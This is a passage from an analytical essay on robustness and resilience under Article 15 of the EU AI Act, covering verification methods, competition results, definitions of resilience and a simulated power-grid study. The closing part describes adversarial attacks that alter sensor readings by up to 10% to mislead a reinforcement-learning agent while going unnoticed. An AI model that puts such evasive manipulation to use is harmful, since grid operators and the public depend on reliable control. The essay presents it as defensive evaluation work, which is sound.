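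The definition compares f(x) with f(x₀), not with the correct answer. If a model classifies a picture of a dog as a cat and no small perturbation changes that output, the model is still locally robust at that picture.

The definition also applies whether a change to the input is accidental or deliberate. A proof that covers every x within ε covers both sensor noise and the worst adversarial example within that distance, so a provider could use it as evidence under both paragraph 4 and paragraph 5 of Article 15. But it provides little evidence of robustness to distribution shift, because a CV with a new job title, for example, is usually not a slightly altered copy of an old one.

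Suppose a lender's system receives a risk score between 0 and 1 for each applicant and rejects those whose score exceeds 0.60. The scores may be off by 0.02 in either direction. A score of 0.50 could have been anything from 0.48 to 0.52, and the system would accept the applicant at any of these scores, so it is locally robust at 0.50. A score of 0.59 could have been anything from 0.57 to 0.61. Part of that range is above the threshold, so the system is not locally robust at 0.59. The same is true of every score between 0.58 and 0.62.

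### Global robustness

A global definition has no fixed input x₀. Fukuda and colleagues use one for networks that output numbers. It needs a domain Ω, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, and a number δ (delta) for the largest acceptable change in the output:

for all x and x′ in Ω with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Because both x and x′ can be anywhere in the domain, the guarantee covers inputs that nobody has collected or tested. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should not lead to drastically different control actions.

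No system with a threshold can meet the seemingly simpler requirement of giving the same output for all similar inputs. In the lender's system, scores of 0.60 and 0.61 lead to different decisions although they differ by only 0.01. A smaller ε does not help, because 0.60 and 0.6001 also lead to different decisions. Moving the threshold only changes which scores are affected, so a system can meet the requirement only by making the same decision about everybody.

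One solution is to set a limit, δ, on how much a numerical output can change. Suppose a model calculates the risk score from an applicant's income and debts, and its provider proves that errors of up to ε in these entries never change the score by more than 0.02. That is a global guarantee with δ = 0.02. Such errors can still change decisions near 0.60, but not for anyone whose score is outside the band from 0.58 to 0.62.

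Another solution is to let the system abstain when it is unsure. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, compare two definitions of this kind, based on the network's confidence in its predictions. Under the older, asymmetric definition, no perturbation may turn a confident prediction into a different one, even if the network is unsure about the new one. Their experiments suggest that this can be too strict even for networks that seem secure. They propose a symmetric definition, which requires two similar inputs to get the same prediction only if the network is confident about both.

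Suppose the lender treats scores near 0.60 as low-confidence and refers those applicants to a member of staff. It must refer everyone between 0.58 and 0.62 to satisfy the asymmetric definition, but only those between 0.59 and 0.61 to satisfy the symmetric one. Under the symmetric definition, an error of 0.02 can still move an applicant from automatic acceptance to human review, but not to automatic rejection.

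This protects applicants only if someone reviews the referred cases. A provider could also satisfy either definition with a network that is rarely confident, so the share of referred cases should be reported with the guarantee.

### How much random tests can miss

If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 4% of applicants fall in the weak band from 0.58 to 0.62. A tester who checks 100 randomly chosen applicants will probably find at least one in that band, since the chance of finding none is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%.

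Rare weaknesses are much harder to find. If only 0.1% of inputs were weak, 100 random tests would miss them about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and the tester would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Yet a lender with 100,000 applicants a year would have about 100 weak cases, and an attacker would look for them.

These figures assume that the tester can tell whether a given input is weak. This is easy when the input is a single score, because the tester only has to check both ends of the range. But a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and no tester can try every combination of small changes to them.

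### The ISO categories

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, divides assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, explains these methods in a non-binding guide to the Act's robustness requirements.

Statistical methods use tests to reach a conclusion with a certain level of confidence. For example, 3,000 random tests without a failure would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.1% of inputs are weak. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds throughout a domain. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. For example, recruiters might check how a CV sorter ranks real scans in a trial. Machine-learning researchers also use "empirical robustness" to mean how often a model withstands adversarial examples in tests.

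According to AESIA, statistics can illustrate that a system keeps its performance, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. Such analysis is not always possible. In one of the guide's examples, the provider of a system that recommends employees for promotion finds no suitable formal method and combines statistical and empirical methods instead.

A second document, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods and describes four properties that a provider can check. Stability means that the output stays the same, or within set limits, while the input varies within a domain. For a classifier, this is close to local robustness. Sensitivity is how much the output varies, and suits systems that output numbers. The δ in the global definition is a limit on sensitivity. AESIA's example is an AI-controlled insulin pump, which must keep its doses within the manufacturer's limits.

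Relevance is about how strongly each input affects the output, so that a person can check whether the system relies on sensible factors. A CV sorter might be perfectly stable and still do badly on relevance if its rankings depended mainly on page layout. Reachability is about whether a system that acts repeatedly in an environment can get to certain states. These may be goals or failures, such as a blackout for a grid controller.

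The four properties help a provider decide what to check. However, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) point out in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* that ISO/IEC 24029-2 lacks performance metrics for these properties and applies mainly to classical tasks such as classification.

A provider can check robustness locally or globally, and AESIA's guide states that for a high-risk system "both must be verified". In the guide's example of local robustness, a classifier that correctly recognises a car in one picture might be required to still recognise it when the picture is rotated by 5 degrees. Local tests find weak points that the developer can fix, but their guarantees do not extend to other pictures. Global guarantees do, but AESIA acknowledges that they are harder to specify when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own. The guide also qualifies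 the duty by tying it to the state of the art for the type of model.

### How a tool proves robustness

Programs called verifiers try to prove such properties for neural networks. Athavale and colleagues explain the basic technique with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its output is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged.

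Suppose the output must never exceed 2.5. A verifier calculates a range for each part. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two gives an output between 0 and 3, and the verifier raises an alarm because 3 is above the limit. The alarm is false, because an output of 3 would require x₂ to be 1 in the sum and 0 in the difference at the same time.

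Fukuda and colleagues describe the usual remedy, branch and bound, in which the verifier splits the problem at a ReLU and treats each case separately. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the output simplifies to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ is smaller, the second ReLU is zero and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2, so the requirement holds in both cases.

A network with thousands of ReLUs may need many splits, and each one can double the number of cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a complete verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time, can therefore take exponentially longer as networks grow. Incomplete verifiers are faster but fail to prove some true properties. The same paper notes that most local verifiers check one neighbourhood at a time, although a network's designers want to know about all the relevant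 ones.

Global robustness is harder to prove because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network. Calculating a range for each run's output and subtracting gives a poor bound. In the tiny network, both outputs lie between 0 and 2, so this method would allow a difference of 2 even for nearly identical inputs. Fukuda and colleagues and Athavale and colleagues instead track the difference between the two runs from layer to layer. If each input differs by at most 0.02, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each differ by at most 0.04. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.08. This proves that the network is globally robust for ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.08, although the true maximum difference is 0.04.

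### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The best overview comes from an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which verifiers must prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 results cover 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

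The winner's results on six of the benchmarks show how much depends on the kind of network:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction for electricity grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
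| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These counts do not measure the share of all images on which a model is robust. For the transformers, for instance, the benchmark's organisers had removed images that were easy to verify and images for which an attack had already found a counterexample.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but the competition set only 18 problems for it, and some involved changes to a single pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and the winner still left more than a third of their problems unsettled. Their designers had kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify. Large language models are transformers with billions of parameters, far more than any network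 in the competition.

Two of the three traffic-sign networks classify more than 95% of clean German test images correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties. The sample was small, with three images per network and five perturbation sizes.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. On the transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the overall winner. It is unclear whether all these proofs are correct, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks and the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A provider that relies on a formal proof would do well to check it with a second verifier.

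### Certified accuracy and attacks

A developer can summarise many local proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for six image classifiers trained to make such proofs easier. The "wide" networks have more neurons per layer. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

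| Data and perturbation size | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
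| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training a classifier to be provably robust greatly reduces its accuracy. Ordinary classifiers get well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images right, while those trained to be provably robust to perturbations of 8/255 get fewer than 60% right, even when the images are unperturbed. A provider of a diagnostic system could hardly justify such a loss of accuracy.

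Certified accuracy also depends on how easy a network is to verify. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network scores almost six percentage points lower than the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images. If all the unsettled images turned out to be robust, the wide network would score higher, at 74.6% against 72.6%. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness also varies enormously with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. A provider therefore can't assume that a retrained model is as robust as its predecessor, even if the design and data are the same.

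Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of images that the model classifies both correctly and robustly. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on that share, because an attack may miss counterexamples.

The competition suggests that simple attacks usually do well. A deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, found all 33 counterexamples that the winner found for the 100-class image classifiers. But on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples from standard attacks, SuperSimple found none and the winner found 45. Although the hidden counterexamples are artificial, they show that a failed attack alone is weak evidence of robustness.

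### The gap between local and global proofs

Proofs of global robustness are limited to much smaller networks. According to Athavale and colleagues, earlier verifiers for the confidence-based version handled about 15 ReLU neurons. Their tool, TwoSafe, handles up to 500 neurons in a wide network, or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. One of the networks they tested recognises human activities from wearable sensors. Fukuda and colleagues' method solved more of 817 test problems than earlier approaches did, but it is incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true property.

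For small control systems, verification tools can settle some safety properties over the whole domain. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests properties that must hold in every state of a controlled system within set bounds. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and disproving six. These properties are easier to prove than global robustness because they involve only one run of the network at a time.

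A provider of a large image classifier or a language model cannot currently follow AESIA's advice exactly, because AESIA describes global robustness as a guarantee that holds for all possible inputs, and no number of tests can provide that. The provider can instead extend its local tests to as much of the expected domain as possible, which the guide also recommends. Testing a broad sample supports a statistical claim about the domain, and the provider should describe it that way.

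### Why distance is hard to define

All these definitions depend on a measure of distance, and the usual one does not always match what people consider a small change. Rotating a picture of a car by 5 degrees hardly matters to a person, but it can change individual pixel values a lot, because pixels along the car's edges may switch from dark to light. A proof of robustness for ε = 2/255 would not cover the rotated picture.

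The provider can measure the angle instead. One VNN-COMP benchmark does something similar with small camera movements, and several tools settled 99 of its 100 problems. But the camera turned by only about 0.00025 degrees, so AESIA's 5 degrees is 20,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because turning a camera is not quite the same as rotating a picture. In practice, testing the car at hundreds of closely spaced angles may be enough, since only the angle varies.

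Small changes are harder to define for text. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, even though only one word changes. A complete rewrite can preserve the meaning. For example, "Led a team of twelve" and "managed 12 people" share no words but should count as nearly the same entry in a CV. AESIA uses the number of changed words in an example with random changes of 5%. That number is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

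Researchers often convert sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in which sentences with similar meanings should lie close together. The VNN-COMP text benchmark uses variants of each sentence that were meant to preserve its meaning. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing the variants' embeddings. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

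These results are hard to translate back into language. A box can contain points that match no sentence, or a sentence with a different meaning, so a counterexample may never occur in practice. A box can also leave out a paraphrase nobody thought of. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger language model that produces the embeddings. If that model placed an unusual CV in the wrong region, the proof would not help.

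The outputs of AI agents are also hard to compare. Two grid controllers might relieve the same overloaded line by switching different equipment, and it is not obvious whether these actions are similar. Tjhay and colleagues had to devise their own similarity score. An agent's actions also change what it encounters next. If a faulty reading changes its first action, it may face a different situation from then on, and comparing its later actions one by one no longer makes much sense. For such systems, it can be more useful to check reachability, for example whether any permitted perturbation can lead to a blackout.

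## What is resilience, and does Article 15 use the word in that sense?

Engineers often use "resilience" to mean the ability to recover after performance has degraded. In Article 15, "resilient" probably means resistant to disturbances, which is nearly the same as robust. The Article's wording fits this sense better, and it touches on recovery in only a few places.

### How engineers define resilience

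*Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018), an introduction to how systems cope with cyber-attacks, distinguishes resilience from robustness. Robustness determines how much damage an unexpected disturbance does, and resilience determines how quickly the system recovers from that damage. An assessment of resilience therefore assumes that a disturbance has already damaged the system.

The AI terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology*, 2022) also covers robustness and resilience in separate clauses. It defines resilience as the ability to return to an operational condition quickly after an incident.

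Many other definitions also include withstanding the disturbance. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 glossary, defines resilience as the ability to prepare for changing conditions, adapt to them, withstand disruptions and recover from them rapidly. This definition is American. The glossary lists EU and U.S. definitions in separate columns, and the EU column is blank for this term. NIST, the US standards institute, traces nearly the same wording to PPD-21, a 2013 presidential directive on critical infrastructure. The glossary's second edition amended 24 terms but not this one. The glossary shows that the EU's experts could accept a broad definition, but it is weak evidence of what the legislature meant by "resilient".

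NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, describes resilience in two ways. It first calls an AI system resilient if it can withstand unexpected events, or if it can keep its functions and degrade "safely and gracefully" when necessary. The next paragraph describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected event. A system that shuts down safely and never restarts would meet the first description but not the second. NIST is revising the framework.

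Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that took shape in the 2000s, usually defines resilience as a system's intrinsic ability to adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance so that required operations continue. Fraunhofer's *System Resilience* reproduces this definition. Recovery is only one form of adjustment, so a control room that calls in extra staff before a storm would also count as resilient.

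The meaning of resilience has widened over time. According to ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), a draft standard on systems resilience, the word originally meant rebounding from a disruption. Engineers later added withstanding stress and, most recently, avoiding it. The final version, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), better known as ISO/IEC 9837, keeps all three meanings. The draft also lists robustness as one of the means of achieving resilience. But SEBoK's *System Resilience*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, notes that some practitioners still count only what a system does after it meets adversity.

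The broad sense is a good design goal because an operator wants a system that does all of these things, but it is awkward for testing. If resilience includes withstanding a disturbance, every robust system is partly resilient, and a claim of "resilience" could rest on either property. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, separates robustness from resilience because checking that a system performs correctly requires different methods from checking that it fails safely. It does not yet include concrete tests for resilience.

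It also matters whether a system recovers by itself or someone has to restore it. In the experiment in *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems* (2024), a robot learned a task from human gestures until its performance was steady, and the researchers then turned off the lights. Its performance dropped, then recovered as it learned again. The paper requires a return to an acceptable state, which need not be the original one. The robot could recover because it was still learning. A CV sorter with fixed parameters can't relearn, so after a lasting change in its inputs someone has to retrain it or switch to another version. Whether that counts as the system's resilience or the company's depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

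### A small lasting loss or a large temporary one

Suppose systems A and B each make 100 decisions an hour and normally get 95% of them right. After the same disturbance, A's accuracy falls to 90% and stays there. B's accuracy falls to 60%, then rises back to 95% at a steady rate over 10 hours.

One way to compare them is to multiply the percentage points lost by the number of hours. A loses 5 point-hours every hour. B's loss, drawn on a graph, is a triangle 35 points high and 10 hours long:

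½ × 35 × 10 = 175 point-hours

At 100 decisions an hour, one point-hour is one additional wrong decision, so the totals are easy to interpret.

| Time since the disturbance | Additional errors by A | Additional errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 33 |
| 10 hours | 50 | 175 |
| 35 hours | 175 | 175 |
| 1 week | 840 | 175 |

A is more robust because it loses less performance at first, while B is more resilient in the narrow sense because it recovers. After 35 hours both have made the same number of additional errors, and from then on B has made fewer.

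This assumes a single disturbance. If a similar one occurred every day, B would make 175 additional errors a day and A would make 120, provided the later disturbances did not reduce A's performance further. B makes fewer additional errors in total only if the disturbances are more than 35 hours apart.

The broader definitions can change which system counts as resilient. The draft of ISO/IEC 9837 defines resilience as the ability to provide the required capability under adversity, and notes that this requirement can differ from the one in normal operation. If the operator requires 85% during a disturbance, A meets the requirement throughout, and B misses it for just over seven hours. A would then be the resilient system, although it never recovers.

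Adding up point-hours also treats a loss of 35 points for one hour as equal to a loss of 5 points for seven hours. This may be reasonable for a CV sorter, as long as the recruiter can reopen the applications it wrongly rejected. But when harm cannot be undone, how far accuracy falls can matter more than the total loss. If B helps to control an electricity grid, an hour at 60% could be enough to cause a blackout, and a hospital that lost power would still have to deal with the consequences after B's accuracy had recovered.

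An operator can deal with this by setting a minimum level as well as a normal one, as *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) does for communication networks. Performance between the two levels is "degraded", and below the minimum the service counts as "interrupted". With a minimum of 80%, A is degraded but never interrupted, while B is interrupted for about 5 hours and 43 minutes. B would count as "recoverable" under the paper's definition because it returns to normal from below the minimum, but recovery does not undo any damage that happened during the interruption.

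A's small loss may go unnoticed, which is a danger of its own. Users would probably see quickly that 40% of decisions were wrong. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% is much harder to spot, especially when the correct answer becomes known only months later, as with loans. A could stay at 90% accuracy because nobody knows it needs repair.

### The Act's "resilient" as an umbrella term

Article 15 uses "resilient" for both accidents and attacks, and Nolte and colleagues treat resilience as what robustness and cybersecurity have in common.

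This explains why the drafters needed a word other than "robust". They had moved attacks from robustness to cybersecurity, so requiring systems to be "robust" against attackers would have confused the two categories again. They could use "resilient" for both.

But the umbrella reading leaves open whether a resilient system has to resist a disruption, recover from it, or do both.

### Resilient as resistant

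Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient "against attempts" by unauthorised third parties to alter them. The word "against" suggests resistance rather than recovery, since a system is protected *against* an attack but recovers *from* one. An attempt can also fail, which leaves nothing to recover from. The wording in paragraph 4, "resilient as possible regarding errors", is more neutral between the two meanings.

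Recital 75, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also suggests that resilience means resistance. It states that systems should be resilient in relation to harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour, and that technical solutions should "prevent or minimise" such behaviour. Prevention happens before performance drops. Minimising could include a quick recovery, but it could equally mean keeping the drop small.

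The best argument that "resilient" and "robustness" describe the same property is that paragraph 4 moves from the first word to the second without any sign that the subject has changed. If resilience meant recovery, the paragraph would require recovery and then give an example of how to meet a different requirement.

The need for a word that covers both accidents and attacks is a good enough reason for Article 15 to use "resilience" as well as "robustness". The usual objection is that a legislature that chooses two words probably means two things. That presumption is useful in a carefully drafted law, but the drafting of Article 15 gives little reason to rely on it. The Act also alternates between "lifecycle" and "lifetime" and between "appropriate" and "adequate", possibly with no intended difference in meaning.

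### Resilient as able to recover

Resilience in Article 15 cannot mean recovery alone. Suppose a CV sorter ranked applicants at random whenever a file contained a typing mistake, then went back to normal with the next file. It would recover within seconds but still be useless, and nobody would call it "as resilient as possible" regarding errors. To be plausible, the recovery reading must include resistance as well as recovery, as the broader engineering definitions do.

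Tjhay and colleagues, who work on AI for electricity grids, emphasize recovery in their definition of resilience. They conclude that the Act highlights robustness but lacks methods to quantify it or to address resilience. They are concerned with measuring these properties, not with how a court would interpret the word "resilience". Still, Article 15 contains little about recovery in their sense.

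One of these is the reference in paragraph 4 to "backup or fail-safe plans". A backup can work in two ways. If a second voltage sensor takes over the moment the first one fails, the controller's performance never drops, so there is nothing to recover from. Engineers call this fault tolerance. The EU's entry for that term in the 2023 glossary gives backup components that automatically "kick in" as an example of redundancy, a word paragraph 4 also uses. If an engineer instead has to load last week's version of a corrupted model, the system is down for a while and then recovers. The phrase "backup plans" covers both, but paragraph 4 introduces it with "technical redundancy solutions", which fits the second sensor better.

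Fail-safe plans limit harm by safely interrupting a system's operation, but they don't make the model recover any sooner. Suppose system B could detect when its accuracy was below 80% and stopped until it was above that level again. It would avoid about 143 of its 175 additional errors, but people would have to make about 570 decisions in the meantime. Such a plan fits NIST's phrase about degrading safely and supports a reading in which resilience includes failing safely. It does not show that the Act requires a return to normal, and fail-safe plans are optional under the Act anyway.

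Paragraph 5 suggests recovery more strongly. It requires measures against AI-specific attacks to include, where appropriate, ones to "detect, respond to, resolve" the attack. Responding and resolving only make sense once an attack is under way or has succeeded. If someone has poisoned the training data of a diagnostic model, resolving the attack would normally involve removing the false records and retraining the model, which is recovery, although the paragraph does not use that word.

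Even so, the provider must resolve the attack, not the loss of performance. A provider could block the attacker and leave the model slightly worse. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide, follows "detect" and "respond" with "recover", where Article 15 has "resolve and control". The verbs in Article 15 also apply only to attacks. Paragraph 4 has nothing similar, so they don't help a hospital whose diagnostic model fails after a change of X-ray machine.

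A better basis for a duty to recover is the general duty in paragraph 1, which does not use the word "resilient". If a disturbance pushes a system below the appropriate level, the system does not comply until its performance returns to that level. Article 20 requires a provider who has reason to consider a system non-compliant to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. These rules give the provider a reason to restore the system, but they set no maximum recovery time and do not require the system to restore itself. The provider could also comply by withdrawing the system from the market.

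### Resilience in other EU laws

EU law has no general definition of resilience, but the legislature defined the word in two laws it adopted in December 2022, while negotiating the AI Act.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2557, covers organisations that provide essential services, such as energy companies and hospitals. Its definition of resilience, reproduced by Fraunhofer, lists eight abilities, including preventing, resisting, absorbing and recovering from an incident. This is the broad engineering sense of the word, which includes recovery.

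The Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. It defines digital operational resilience as a firm's ability to build, assure and review its operational integrity and reliability. The firm needs the technical capabilities to maintain its services and their quality, "including throughout disruptions". The definition focuses on continuity and does not mention recovery, but other articles require firms to have response and recovery plans and to be able to restore their data from backups.

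These laws support both sides of the argument about Article 15. The EU's laws on resilience include recovery, either in the definition or in the detailed rules, so a court might expect the AI Act to use the word in a similar way. But the drafters knew how to write "recover" when they wanted to require it, and they did not write it in Article 15. Both definitions also apply only within their own laws and describe organisations. A bank can have a recovery plan, a crisis team and a second data centre, whereas a CV sorter is a product, and much of what happens after it fails depends on the people around it.

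The older General Data Protection Regulation supports the narrower reading. Article 32(1) lists the "resilience" of processing systems in one point and the ability to restore access to personal data after an incident in the next. If resilience already included recovery, the second point would be partly redundant. The comparison is useful because both this provision and Article 15 apply the word to technical systems without defining it.

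Some high-risk AI systems will also be subject to one of these other laws. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), an AI system that supports a financial service falls under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets rules on resilience testing, incident reporting and oversight of suppliers. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system therefore needs a plan in case the system fails, whatever "resilient" means in Article 15, and will probably ask the provider to help with that plan.

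The same paper warns that such rules can miss typical AI failures. Companies often measure a disruption by how long a service was unavailable. System B answered every request during its worst hour, so that measure would show no disruption, although 40% of its answers were wrong at the start. Recovery plans for AI therefore need a trigger based on output quality.

### The German, French and Spanish texts

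All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic. When they differ, the Court of Justice interprets the provision by its purpose and the general scheme of the law, rather than simply following the English text or the majority of versions.

In paragraph 4, the German version requires systems to be as *widerstandsfähig* (literally "able to resist") as possible, and the Spanish version uses *resistentes* ("resistant"). Both support the resistance reading. The French version uses *résilience*, which is as ambiguous as the English word.

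The German and Spanish versions of the AI Act translate "resilience" with words for resistance, although both languages have a closer equivalent. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the Digital Operational Resilience Act use *Resilienz* in their German titles and *resiliencia* in their Spanish ones.

This could still be a matter of style. Article 15(4) needed an adjective, so the noun *Resilienz* would not have fit, and *widerstandsfähig* is an ordinary German translation of "resilient". Translators also don't always distinguish the technical terms. Danish Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2026), the Danish edition of ISO/IEC 9837, translates "systems resilience" in its title as *systemrobusthed*, or "system robustness", even though the standard explicitly covers recovery. The language versions therefore add some weight to the resistance reading, but they would not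 be enough without the wording and structure of the English text.

### What each reading would change for a provider

The umbrella reading mainly affects how a provider organises its evidence. The provider of a grid controller, for example, could list every disruption that might reduce performance, then assign faulty sensors to paragraph 4 and manipulated readings to paragraph 5, using some of the same tests for both. How much it had to prove about recovery would depend on which of the other readings it combined with this one.

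If "resilient" means resistant, a system is judged mainly by how far its performance falls when something goes wrong. System A would pass if 90% is an appropriate level for its purpose. System B would probably fail because its performance drops to 60%, and its full recovery ten hours later would not make up for the drop. Its provider would have to make the model less sensitive to the disturbance or add a backup that takes over during the worst hours.

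If resilience also includes recovery, the provider would need to show before release how the system or its operator detects a loss of performance, how they restore it and how long that takes. It would also have to test the procedure, since an untested backup may not work. System A could then be the one that falls short. Even if 90% were acceptable for a while, it would be hard to call System A "as resilient as possible" if it stayed at that level when the provider could have restored 95% by retraining the model overnight.

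The choice of reading matters more for accidents than for attacks, because paragraph 5 already requires measures to respond to and resolve attacks where appropriate. Under the resistance reading, the provider of a CV sorter could wait until a new file format caused errors and then work out how to repair the model, as long as it acted immediately. The recovery reading would require the provider to have a tested way to restore the sorter before the first customer used it.

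Reading "resilience" as resistance fits Article 15 better, but a provider would be unwise to rely on that reading for a system that can cause serious harm. Risk management under Article 9 covers foreseeable failures either way, and a provider that knows its model can fail will struggle to justify having no plan to restore it.

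## How can robustness and resilience be measured on the same system?

In 2025, Tjhay and colleagues used a simulated electricity grid to measure the robustness and resilience of one AI system, which recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines. The system performed well under random faults and small calculated changes to its input data, but badly against an attacker that the researchers had trained to mislead it. The robustness results are fairly easy to interpret, but the resilience results are not, mainly because they seem to cover only the time when the grid was still running.

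### An assistant for overloaded power lines

A power line that carries too much current heats up, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. The current then shifts to other lines and can overload them too, so a local problem can grow into a blackout. Control-room dispatchers prevent this through congestion management, which means changing how lines connect at a substation or having some power plants produce more and others less.

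In the study's use case, a dispatcher monitors the grid in five-minute steps. The AI assistant flags situations that need attention and recommends an action, along with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for another or work out an action by hand.

Tjhay and colleagues call this a high-risk task but do not check that classification against the Act. Annex III covers safety components in electricity supply, and an assistant meant to keep lines from overloading seems to fit. Recital 55 makes this less certain because it describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people. A provider could argue that the dispatcher protects the grid and the assistant only gives advice.

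That argument is weak if the dispatcher relies on the assistant to notice problems, because a missed warning could leave an overload unattended. Article 6(3), which exempts systems with little bearing on a decision, probably wouldn't help either, since the assistant proposes the decision. The case would be stronger for a tool that only looks for a cheaper solution after the dispatcher has found a safe one.

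The study is part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report in the EU's research database CORDIS, the project also covers full control by AI. A provider of a fully AI-controlled system could not argue that the system only gives advice.

### The simulation and the bad data

Tjhay and colleagues tested an existing agent in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator, on a standard test network with 14 buses (the nodes where lines, power plants and consumers connect). The agent had been trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. The results are averages over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps. At five minutes per step, a full episode lasts 28 days.

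No dispatcher took part, so the agent's choices went straight to the simulated grid. A dispatcher might have prevented some of the failures by rejecting bad recommendations.

In every step, the agent receives readings of power generation, demand and line flows. The researchers altered these readings but not the grid itself, which was affected only when the misled agent acted. They used three sources of bad data:

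- **Random faults** imitate broken sensors and lost measurements. In each step there is a fixed chance, between 20% and 100%, that a new fault begins. A fifth of the faults set a reading to zero and the rest multiply it by a random factor. Faults last half an hour on average, so at the 100% setting about six are active at any time.
- **A gradient-based attack** estimates how each reading affects the agent's preference for its best action, then shifts the readings to make that action look worse. It can do this in every step, but may change no reading by more than 10%. Earlier research had found that a grid's usual data checks cannot detect changes up to that size.
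- **A learned attacker**, itself trained by reinforcement learning, chooses when to interfere and how. It can steer the agent towards a particular action with changes of up to 10%, or replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number.

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 covers random faults, and paragraph 5 covers the two attacks. Tjhay and colleagues leave out other attacks in paragraph 5, such as those on the model itself, reasoning that grid operators keep their models in secure IT systems and can quickly restore or retrain them.

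The two attacks are not directly comparable because the learned attacker can exceed the 10% limit. If it does more damage, its better timing may be only part of the reason. A simple plausibility check would probably catch a reading of zero on a busy line, although Tjhay and colleagues describe both attacks as designed to go unnoticed by human experts.

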